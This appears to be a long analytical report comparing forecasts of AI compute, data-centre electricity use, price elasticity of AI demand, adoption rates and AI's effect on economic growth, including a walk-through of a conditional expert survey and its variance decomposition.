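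Utilisation can considerably change the total electricity used, but forecasts seldom draw attention to it. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* (2026), a Turkish report on the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*, says the world has 120 GW of data centres of all kinds and will add another 120 GW by 2030. Running 240 GW continuously for a year would take 2,100 TWh. The IEA forecasts 1,000 TWh, so it must expect average use of just under half of capacity. If operators reached 60%, the same data centres would use about 1,260 TWh.

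### One electricity forecast, two amounts of compute

In 2025 the IEA published a base case and three alternatives for all data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

| Case | Electricity in 2035 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Over 1,700 TWh | Faster adoption and fewer supply problems |
| Base | About 1,200 TWh | Industry plans, limited by supply |
| High Efficiency | 970 TWh | Same use of AI, with better hardware and software |
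| Headwinds | About 700 TWh | Slower adoption and local bottlenecks |

If data centres used 850 TWh in 2035, it could mean a lot of very efficient AI or not much AI at all.

The IEA's base forecast for 2030 has changed little, from 945 TWh in 2025 to 950 in the first half of 2026 and 1,000 in November. The IEA also cut the near-term part of its Lift-Off scenario because of shortages, but now sees a chance of even higher demand after 2030.

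The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. TRT Haber gives the increase as 350 TWh, which implies a rise from about 175 to 525 TWh. Epoch's growth rate for compute, 2.5-fold a year, would mean nearly 100-fold over the same five years. Whether these fit together depends on how quickly compute per unit of electricity improves:

| | Slower efficiency gains | Faster efficiency gains |
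|---|---|---|
| Compute per unit of electricity | 1.4-fold a year | 2-fold a year |
| AI electricity by 2030 | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Compute by 2030 | 16-fold | 96-fold |

Two people could therefore both accept the IEA's figure while expecting amounts of compute that differ sixfold.

There is some evidence for each column. In 2025 the installed stock of compute tripled while AI-focused data centres used only 50% more electricity, which suggests that efficiency doubled. But the two figures cover different things, and companies need time to install the chips they buy. OpenAI's figures are a better guide because they cover a single company. Epoch estimates that in each of the past two years OpenAI's power capacity tripled and its compute grew about 4-fold, so efficiency rose only 1.3-fold a year. If that is typical, the IEA's forecast implies that compute growth will slow to about 1.7-fold a year.

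The two columns still agree after 2030 only if every rate continues. If the efficiency gains in the right-hand column dropped to 1.4-fold a year while compute still grew 2.5-fold, AI's electricity use would grow 18-fold from 2030 to 2035, to over 9,000 TWh a year. In the left-hand column, it would triple again. The world uses about 30,000 TWh of electricity a year today, so compute growth would almost certainly slow before 2035.

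### Why one range runs from 7 to 1,436 TWh

Academic models of AI electricity disagree far more than the IEA's cases do. Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, project between 7 and 1,436 TWh for 2030. They fitted a curve to 26 models, in which the energy needed to train a model rises with its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) to the power 0.878. They then made three assumptions for each scenario. These are the two extremes:

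| Input | "Baseline" | "Green AI" | Effect on 2030 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in model size per year | 100% | 20% | 9.4-fold |
| Yearly fall in energy use from better hardware | 10% | 35% | 5.1-fold |
| Large training runs per year | 20 | 5 | 4-fold |

The effect of model size, for example, is

$$\left(\frac{2.0}{1.2}\right)^{0.878\times5}\approx9.4$$

The published totals fit five years of growth. Together, the three effects produce a roughly 190-fold difference, which matches the published range, allowing for rounding.

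All three inputs push electricity use in the same direction, so the scenario with the fastest model growth also has the slowest hardware improvement. Fast model growth with fast hardware improvement is at least as plausible, since a booming industry can spend more on better chips. Combining the Baseline's model growth and training runs with Green AI's hardware would give about 280 TWh.

The scenarios also all assume that running models takes 50 times as much energy as training them, that buildings add 30%, and that a multiplier of ten covers energy use outside the data centre. Each unit of training energy therefore becomes $51\times1.3\times10=663$ units in the total. When Chen, Gao and Zou varied only the ratio of running to training energy and the multiplier for outside use, their estimates for a single middle scenario ranged from 28 to 530 TWh.

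The multiplier of ten makes the 1,436 TWh hard to compare with the IEA's forecast, which covers only data centres. Without the multiplier, the Baseline falls to about 144 TWh, less than the 175 TWh that AI-focused data centres probably used in 2025. AI's electricity use has already passed the level in the 7 TWh scenario. The range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, but it is a poor guide to how much electricity AI might use.

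In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project that six large technology companies will use 239 to 295 TWh in 2030, up from 118 in 2024. Their scenarios assume that the companies expand their sites by 15%, 25% or 35% a year. Those rates alone would make the highest 2030 total more than twice the lowest, but the model combines them with each company's share of AI-intensive work, which reduces the difference to 23%.

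The paper's claim that its result is consistent with the IEA's 945 TWh is doubtful. Epoch estimates that five of the six companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept that share and AI-focused data centres used 525 TWh in 2030, the five companies would need about 370 TWh for AI alone.

### Compute to 2050

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, January 2026) projected global compute as part of an estimate of how many AI systems with mind-like traits could exist. Its five scenarios differ in how much the world spends on AI chips each year and how long chips keep getting better for the price. The table gives peak capacity in units of $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations per second. The spending figures for the two conservative scenarios follow from Shiller's estimate of about $100 billion for 2025.

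| Scenario | Yearly spending on chips, once it levels off | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly conservative | $0.1 trillion | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rather conservative | $0.3 trillion | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 20 |
| Moderate | $1 trillion | 6.2 | 75 | 232 | 325 |
| Rather optimistic | $2.5 trillion | 7.1 | 193 | 1,580 | 3,970 |
| Highly optimistic | $5 trillion | 11 | 273 | 5,030 | 31,100 |

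Shiller notes that $2.5 trillion is slightly less than the world spends on passenger vehicles, and $5 trillion is about what it spends on information technology. He does not expect electricity to be a major limit below about $10^{24}$ operations per second, because companies could afford it and would work harder on efficiency if electricity ran short. He also treats the scenarios as lower bounds, since they leave out any speed-up from AI that helps design chips.

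If current growth continues, computing power would reach the levels in the upper half of the table during 2030. Epoch's 15 million H100-equivalents amount to about 0.15 units at the numerical precision that Shiller's figures imply. Growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 5.9 units in January 2030 and 15 a year later. All three of the higher scenarios fall within that range, so even knowing the exact amount of compute in 2030 might not show which one the world is following.

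The moderate and rather optimistic scenarios are the closest published example of forecasts that agree at first and then diverge. They differ by 15% in 2030, by a factor of 2.6 in 2035 and by a factor of almost 7 in 2040. If both scenarios needed the same electricity per operation, power demand would differ just as much, and someone planning power stations from the 2030 figure would have no warning of the later gap.

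The two scenarios are an imperfect comparison, though, because in 2030 they agree on spending and compute per dollar as well as on the total. If spending grows steadily, it rises about 5-fold by then in both, and compute per dollar rises about 4-fold. They differ in when growth stops. In the moderate scenario, spending ends up 10 times as high as in 2025 and compute per dollar 16 times as high, so yearly production of compute is 160 times its 2025 level. In the rather optimistic scenario, spending ends up 25 times as high and compute per dollar 64 times as high, so yearly production is 1,600 times its 2025 level.

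We found no two published forecasts among these that reach the same 2030 total from clearly different component figures and then continue to 2040. Forecasters would have to publish chip numbers, efficiency and utilisation separately, for several dates, to produce such a pair.

### Letting the model choose the spending

Shiller assumes a level of spending on chips, so his calculation doesn't test whether an economy could afford $5 trillion a year or whether people would want to spend that much. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model. Like TARGETS, GATE is an integrated assessment model, but it links AI development to the economy rather than climate to population.

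The model has three linked parts. In the AI part, investment buys chips and pays for research that improves hardware and software. The result is "effective compute", the amount of compute adjusted for better algorithms. The automation part translates effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The economic part calculates output and wages, and some of the output pays for the next round of investment. Adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive.

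This loop removes some inconsistent scenarios. A user cannot combine enormous spending on chips with AI that does almost no useful work, because the spending would not pay for itself.

People with different worldviews would choose different parameters. A scaling maximalist would set high returns to research and a fairly low threshold for the effective compute needed to automate most work. Someone who thinks memory, transformers or turbines are the main bottleneck would raise the adjustment costs. An economic skeptic would also raise them, and would make it harder for cheap AI work to substitute for the tasks that people still do, so that those tasks limit output. This captures only part of the skeptic's view, because the adjustment costs represent slow investment in chips, while the skeptic also expects firms to reorganise slowly.

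GATE poses a more basic problem for paradigm-shift advocates, because it assumes that enough effective compute will automate any task. As with Epoch's earlier model, the Direct Approach, a user who rejects that assumption can only set the compute requirement extremely high. The forecast then looks the same as one from someone who accepts the assumption but expects AGI to need a great deal of compute.

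## Scenarios for AI demand and deployment

Forecasts of what AI companies' customers will do with all this compute often run four quantities together:

- use, meaning whether people or firms use AI at all
- spending, meaning how much they pay for it
- integration, meaning how far AI has become part of their regular work
- effect on output, meaning how much more they produce because of it

The same firms can score high on one measure of AI adoption and low on another. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but the executives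 themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years.

Spending is even more uneven. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* covers US firms that use the company's corporate cards. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for AI, but 1% of firms accounted for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so thousands of ordinary firms could sign up with little effect on those two companies' revenue.

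### How demand responds to price

Economists measure the response of demand to price by its elasticity, the percentage change in use when the price rises by 1%. It is normally negative, because people use less of something that costs more. If the elasticity $e$ is constant and the price changes by a factor $P$, use changes by a factor of $P^{e}$ and spending by $P^{1+e}$. For a tenfold fall in price, $P$ is 0.1:

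| Elasticity | Use | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.2-fold | Falls to about a third |
| −1 | 10-fold | Unchanged |
| −1.5 | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |

Forecasters who agree on what AI will be able to do, and at what price, can still disagree about demand. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match a good paralegal by 2028, at a tenth of today's price. If one assumes a price elasticity of demand of −0.5 and the other assumes −1.5, their forecasts of use will differ tenfold, and so will their forecasts of revenue.

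Total compute also depends on why the price fell. If each task needs a tenth as much compute, total compute changes in line with spending, so it either falls to a third or triples. If AI companies instead accept lower profits, each task needs as much compute as before, and the total rises 3.2-fold or 32-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies bill, fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main cause of faster price cuts. The paper attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better software and model design rather than better chips. But it calculates their contribution as the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain, which could include other causes.

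In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated the price elasticity of demand using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies sell access to the same open-source models. Their simplest estimate was −0.55, but it was biased because better models cost more and attract more use. Comparing prices for the same model gave −1.08, and also accounting for lasting differences between sellers gave −1.11.

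Those figures include customers who switch to a cheaper seller without using more AI. Total demand must therefore be less elastic, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total spending in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

They also found that the price of AI as good as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 because customers moved to better models. A forecaster who gives an elasticity therefore has to say which price it refers to.

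Some evidence points to a stronger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes discounts in the summer of 2026 that reached about 60% on one OpenAI model and 90% on another. Daily use of the two models rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold, so spending on them would have risen about 2.2-fold and 1.4-fold. But both models were less than three weeks old, so use was probably growing anyway, and some customers may have switched from other models or sellers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an elasticity equivalent to −1.42 in a simulated market, which shows that cheaper AI could raise total spending but is not evidence of how real customers behave.

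Corporate AI spending in late 2026 fits a price elasticity of demand near −1. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October. The average price per million tokens fell 21%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If both figures cover the same purchases and period, token use rose about 29%, which would mean an elasticity of −1.07 if price were the only cause.

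Use had been growing for reasons other than price, so the fall in the average price probably didn't cause all of the growth. Customers also caused part of that fall by choosing cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some firms had made such models the default for their staff.

### The same technology with different demand

A November 2026 study of AI video generation, *Measured from the feed*, shows how much demand can matter when the technology is the same. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues counted the public videos on OpenAI's Sora service for 54 days, tracked another company's public counter for 90 days, and added figures published by six other providers. They then modelled the electricity use and emissions from generating the videos, storing them and training the models.

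| | Videos a year | Electricity | Emissions (CO₂-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.2 billion | 0.7 TWh | 0.12 million tonnes |
| 2030, Usage stagnation | 7.2 billion | 0.4 TWh | 0.07 million tonnes |
| 2030, Reference | 92 billion | 54 TWh | 9.2 million tonnes |
| 2030, Mass adoption | 430 billion | 250 TWh | 43 million tonnes |

In the Reference scenario, the number of videos doubles each year for three years and then grows by 60%, a 12.8-fold increase over four years. Electricity use and emissions grow about 74-fold because videos also become longer and sharper. Those changes alone would raise the energy needed per video 20.9-fold, but better hardware and software reduce the increase to 8.8-fold. Two forecasters who agreed on the number of videos could still disagree widely about electricity use.

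The Mass adoption scenario has the same technology and video quality as the Reference scenario, but the number of videos grows 60-fold, so demand accounts for the entire 4.7-fold difference in electricity use. Its 250 TWh would be almost half of what the IEA's forecast implies for all AI-focused data centres in 2030. Coignion and colleagues present it as a sensitivity test, not a forecast. The model leaves out prices and chip shortages, and they point out that OpenAI closed Sora in 2026, so demand for video can also shrink quickly.

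They call their estimates a lower bound because they exclude video editing, audio and the growth of the models. But they also assume that software improvements cut the energy per video by only about 10% a year, which may push the estimates up. They calculate that keeping emissions flat in the Reference scenario would require a cut of about 75% a year. The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task falls by at least 90% a year. Video may well improve more slowly than that, but 10% looks too low for a lower bound.

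### Where is AI on the adoption curve?

New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain. A common formula for the share of adopters is

$$A(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ sets the speed and $t_0$ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling.

Forecasters can infer little about the ceiling on AI adoption from early data. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and the share that said they do rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Curves with ceilings of 100% and 30% fit both points equally well. The first reaches 50% around the end of 2028. By October 2027 it would be at 35% and the second at 28%, so another year of data would help to distinguish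 them.

Census figures show no levelling off in businesses' use of AI, which has even run slightly ahead of what businesses expected. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 20% to 23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to be using AI within six months. Adoption may have levelled off among Ramp's customers, however. Kharazian wrote in October that AI seemed to be at the top of the S-curve, because few new firms on Ramp were starting to pay for it.

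Different surveys also give very different levels. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption in late 2025 at about 18% of firms but 41% of workers, partly because large firms use AI more and employ more people. Question wording also affects the results. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI was about 12% in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*), but between those dates the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. The share reached 40.7% by October 2026, and this later rise is real growth because the question stayed the same.

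### The dispute over speed

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change, not about the technology itself. The dispute over diffusion fits this description well. Narayanan and Kapoor take electrification as their model, and add that safety slows adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. Of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis tested well but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

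The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had already used ChatGPT for help with clinical decisions. People can consult a chatbot without waiting for their employer to install anything. The group also expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and thinks superintelligent AI could help reduce the bureaucracy that slows everyone else.

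The two sides disagree even about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor guide to importance, since an official could base a major policy on a single chatbot conversation. This is a fair objection to using hours to measure influence, but economic output depends much more on how people spend their working time.

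AI agents should make fast diffusion more likely, because they can work without waiting for a person. Stevens (2026) reasoned in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that if agents worked around the clock, weekends would account for a growing share of business token use. Instead, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions, according to Freedom Bunker.

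This is good evidence that employees still start most AI work. It doesn't show how long agents then work unaided, since usage would also follow the working week if employees started agents on Monday morning and left them to run for eight hours. Nor does it cover the use of AI inside AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects the largest effects. OpenAI describes one such use in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. Its models helped rewrite the software that runs them, which helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. That makes AI cheaper to deploy, but customers still have to reorganise how they work.

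Token spending on Ramp rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% across August and September. Yet OpenAI said that its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Ramp's customers are therefore a poor guide to the whole market, which includes consumers and firms abroad.

The evidence from 2026 supports fast diffusion for use and slow diffusion for integration and output. It cannot settle how quickly AGI would spread.

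### What separates the growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ by a factor of more than 400. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 of them, including these:

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points | Firms profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks, and savings rise slowly |
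| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points | AI cuts task costs by 30%, but slower sectors hold back the total |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68–1.3 points | Higher estimates for the same tasks, or a repeat of past technology booms |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | Wide adoption, with AI replacing up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 points | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE, 2025 | 30 points | Enough compute can automate any task |

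Some of these forecasts are for productivity and others for total output, but that explains little of the range. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumed that AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each task where it was used. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and because labour is only part of total cost, the estimated gain in productivity is about 0.7% over ten years.

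Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year, which is also well above Acemoglu's figure.

The larger gap, between 1.5 points and 18 or more, depends on bottlenecks. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of all work for free, the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks, and nothing can substitute for those tasks. Output then grows by a factor of

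$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If AI does 4.6% of the work, output rises by about 5% over ten years, which adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. If AI does half the work, output doubles, which adds about 7 points a year. If it does 90%, output rises tenfold, which adds about 26 points a year. Under these assumptions, explosive growth requires AI to do nearly all the work.

In GATE, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. The formula gives a 1.4-fold rise in output for that share, so most of GATE's growth must come from other sources, such as heavy investment or substituting cheap AI work for other tasks. A skeptic could accept GATE's forecast of AI capability and still reject its growth forecast on this point alone. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

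Growth figures can also leave out things people care about. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that we could not infer from even a hundredfold rise in world output whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying what an AI can do, and estimating how long that AI would need to develop the technology. Forecasters who agree about how quickly AI will improve may still disagree about how hard a given technology is to build.

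### When revenue falls short

GATE calculates what a planner would invest for the long-term good of society. Cunningham reports that the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly 60 times what the largest technology companies invested that year. Unlike the planner, companies have to raise the money from customers, lenders or shareholders.

The elasticity of demand therefore matters for compute too. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI expects its revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Suppose its prices halve over that time and its customers respond like the market as a whole. With an elasticity of −1.5, the lower prices would raise revenue 1.4-fold, and new customers, better models and new uses would have to raise it another 2.1-fold. With an elasticity of −0.5, the lower prices would cut revenue by 29%, so those other factors would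 have to raise it 4.2-fold.

If revenue reached only $70 billion, OpenAI would have to raise another $35 billion or buy less compute. It already had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter of 2026. AI companies with idle chips would probably cut prices to attract more use. If demand is elastic, the cuts would increase revenue and help pay for the next chips, but if not, they would reduce revenue further and investment would fall again.

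The higher compute scenarios therefore depend on enough demand to pay for the chips. If AI companies could spend half their revenue on chips, they would need revenue of $2 trillion a year in Shiller's moderate scenario and $5 trillion in his rather optimistic one. Someone who expects an elasticity of −0.5 can accept those scenarios only if they also expect new uses to grow fast enough to outweigh falling prices.

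Companies order chips and power equipment years ahead, so compute could keep growing as in the higher scenarios for a year or two after revenue had fallen behind.

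## Measuring the disagreement behind a forecast

Cunningham concluded from his collection of growth forecasts that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about economics. Testing this requires asking the same people about both.

The method for doing so is conditional elicitation. Each forecaster gives a probability for each scenario, then forecasts the outcome on the assumption that the scenario happens. If a forecaster gives scenario $s$ a probability $p_s$ and expects the outcome $m_s$ in it, their overall forecast should be

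$$m=\sum_s p_s\,m_s$$

Researchers can then see how two people with the same $m$ arrived at it.

### Three scenarios put to five groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this method in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took about eight hours to complete and described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The growth figures below are the economists' median forecasts for the US economy, averaged over the five years before each date.

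| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Average probability | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driving anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and years of research in months or days | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
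| Overall forecast | | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, match the overall forecast, since 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 is about 2.5. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people would use it. METR found that AI could do 12-hour software tasks half the time by February 2026, which suggests that AI had roughly met the software part of the slow scenario before the survey closed.

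The next table compares the groups' median forecasts for 2050. "AI experts" are the company employees and policy researchers together, and the labour force is everyone who works or is looking for work.

| | Chance of rapid scenario | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid scenario | Adults in labour force, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
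| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The paper's headline figure for the rapid scenario, around 4% growth, is the median for economists and AI experts combined. This would be about as fast as the American boom of 1951–1973 and far below the 30% that some models produce. In the same scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023.

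About 62% of American adults were in the labour force in early 2026, so a rate of 55% would be a fall of seven percentage points. But the economists expected the rate to fall to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, partly because the population is ageing. AI would therefore account for about four of those points, or roughly 10 million people.

Economists and superforecasters gave similar figures for growth and the labour force, but they disagreed about how much people would use AI. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 62% of their working hours by 2050, while the median superforecaster expected 33%. The superforecasters still expected slightly more growth.

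Groups with similar forecasts also supported different policies. The public's overall forecasts for growth and employment were close to the economists', yet 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them supported.

These forecasts come from people willing to spend a working day on the subject. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Reweighting for experience and region made little difference, but it cannot correct for any unusual interest in AI among respondents. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

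### Splitting up the variance

To find out what the economists disagreed about, Karger and colleagues combined their forecasts and split up the variance:

1. Fit a probability distribution to each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, once overall and once for the rapid scenario.
2. Work out what these imply for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
3. Build a pool of possible outcomes by choosing a forecaster at random, using that person's probabilities to choose a scenario, and drawing an outcome from their distribution for it.
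4. Split the variance of the pool into four parts.

Let $Y$ be the outcome, $R$ the scenario (rapid or not) and $I$ the forecaster. Let $\mu_{R,I}$ be what forecaster $I$ expects in scenario $R$, and $\mu_R$ the pool's mean in that scenario. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid R,I)]+E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{R,I}\mid R)]+E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_R\mid I)]+\mathrm{Var}(E[\mu_R\mid I])$$

The first term is each forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario, and the second is disagreement between forecasters about the scenario's effects. The third is each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and the fourth is disagreement between forecasters about a scenario's probability.

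For example, Ana and Ben both forecast 2.5% growth. Ana gives rapid AI a 10% chance and expects 7% growth if it arrives. Ben gives it a 50% chance but expects only 3% growth. Without rapid AI, they both expect 2%. Within each scenario, both forecasts have a standard deviation of one percentage point.

The pool's chance of rapid AI is 30%. Ben thinks rapid AI is five times as likely as Ana does, so he contributes five sixths of the pool's probability of rapid AI and she contributes one sixth. The pool's mean growth is therefore 3.67% in the rapid scenario and 2% otherwise. The gap is 1.67 percentage points, and its square is 2.78.

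| Part of the variance | Calculation | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 1² | 1.00 | 44% |
| Disagreement about effects | 0.3 × (1/6 × 5/6) × (7 − 3)² | 0.67 | 30% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | Average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, times 2.78 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Disagreement about probability | Variance of 0.1 and 0.5, times 2.78 | 0.11 | 5% |

Ana and Ben disagree about both probability and effects, and the disagreement about effects counts six times as much. Their shared forecast of 2.5% shows neither disagreement.

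The survey results are even more lopsided. This table combines the two kinds of uncertainty:

| Forecast | Uncertainty | Disagreement about effects | Disagreement about probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth by 2030, economists | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Growth by 2050, economists | 80% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Labour force in 2050, economists | 60% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Labour force in 2050, AI experts | 38% | 62% | 0.7% |

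Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty that individual economists report. Nearly all of the rest comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues therefore reject Cunningham's conclusion.

The method gives little weight to disagreement about a scenario's probability if the group thinks the scenario would not change the outcome much. Ana's and Ben's probabilities differ fivefold, but this difference accounts for only 5% of the variance because the pool's two means are close together. For growth by 2030, the third and fourth terms together make up 5.1% of the economists' variance. With the same scenario means, disagreement about probability could not have accounted for more than 5.1%, even if some economists had been certain that rapid AI would arrive and the rest certain that it would not.

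The result could easily be different in a group that expects larger effects. In an example in the paper's appendix, one forecaster expects rapid AI to raise growth to 6% and another expects 8%, and their disagreement about the probability of rapid AI counts for over three times as much as their disagreement about its effects. Some of the forecasters Cunningham compared expected far larger effects, so his conclusion may be right for them while the opposite is true of these economists.

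The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it treats two economists who agree about the effects of both but disagree about which is likelier as disagreeing about effects. The economists disagreed most about the probability of the slow scenario. A quarter of them put it below 17% and another quarter above 60%. But the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so correcting this would probably move only about two of the 16 percentage points in the first row.

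Some answers are also inconsistent. Someone might give the rapid AI scenario a 50% chance and give growth a standard deviation of 3 points in that scenario, but only 2 points overall. This is impossible, because the rapid scenario alone would contribute 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 to the variance, more than the total of 2² = 4. The team asked people to correct some kinds of inconsistency and dropped the impossible answers from this analysis. According to the appendix, these made up 6% to 16% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, and up to 42% of the public's. The main text gives a higher range for economists, 11% to 21%.

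"Effects" is also a broad category, covering how quickly firms adopt AI, whether cheap AI work can replace human work, and how governments respond. The study therefore shows that economists disagree about some step between capability and output, but not which one. A follow-up could ask for growth forecasts that assume both rapid AI progress and AI use in, for example, 40% of working hours. If those forecasts were much closer to each other, most of the disagreement would have been about adoption.

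### What quartiles and written reasons add

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month for three years. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether someone has changed their mind, whereas the results of two separate surveys may differ only because different people answered.

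In February 2026 the panel answered a short version of the economic survey. Karger and colleagues report these forecasts of growth by 2050, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets:

| | Overall | In the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.0% (2.2–3.4%) | 4.0% (3.1–5.6%) |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% (2.5–5.0%) | 6.0% (3.7–11.1%) |
| Computer scientists | 3.0% (2.2–5.0%) | 5.5% (3.8–10.0%) |
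| Public | 3.0% (2.2–4.2%) | 5.0% (3.5–7.8%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (2.1–3.0%) | 3.4% (2.5–5.1%) |

Four of the five groups have the same overall median, 3.0%, but this hides their disagreement. A quarter of the computer scientists expected growth of at least 5%, while three quarters of the economists expected no more than 3.4%. The groups' medians also differ in the conditional forecasts.

The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the main study's figure. Opinions may have shifted over the winter, or the panel may contain different kinds of economists. Yet the median forecast of growth by 2030 was 2.5% in both. This is consistent with the small effect economists expect from rapid AI. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, making it ten percentage points more likely raises the growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points.

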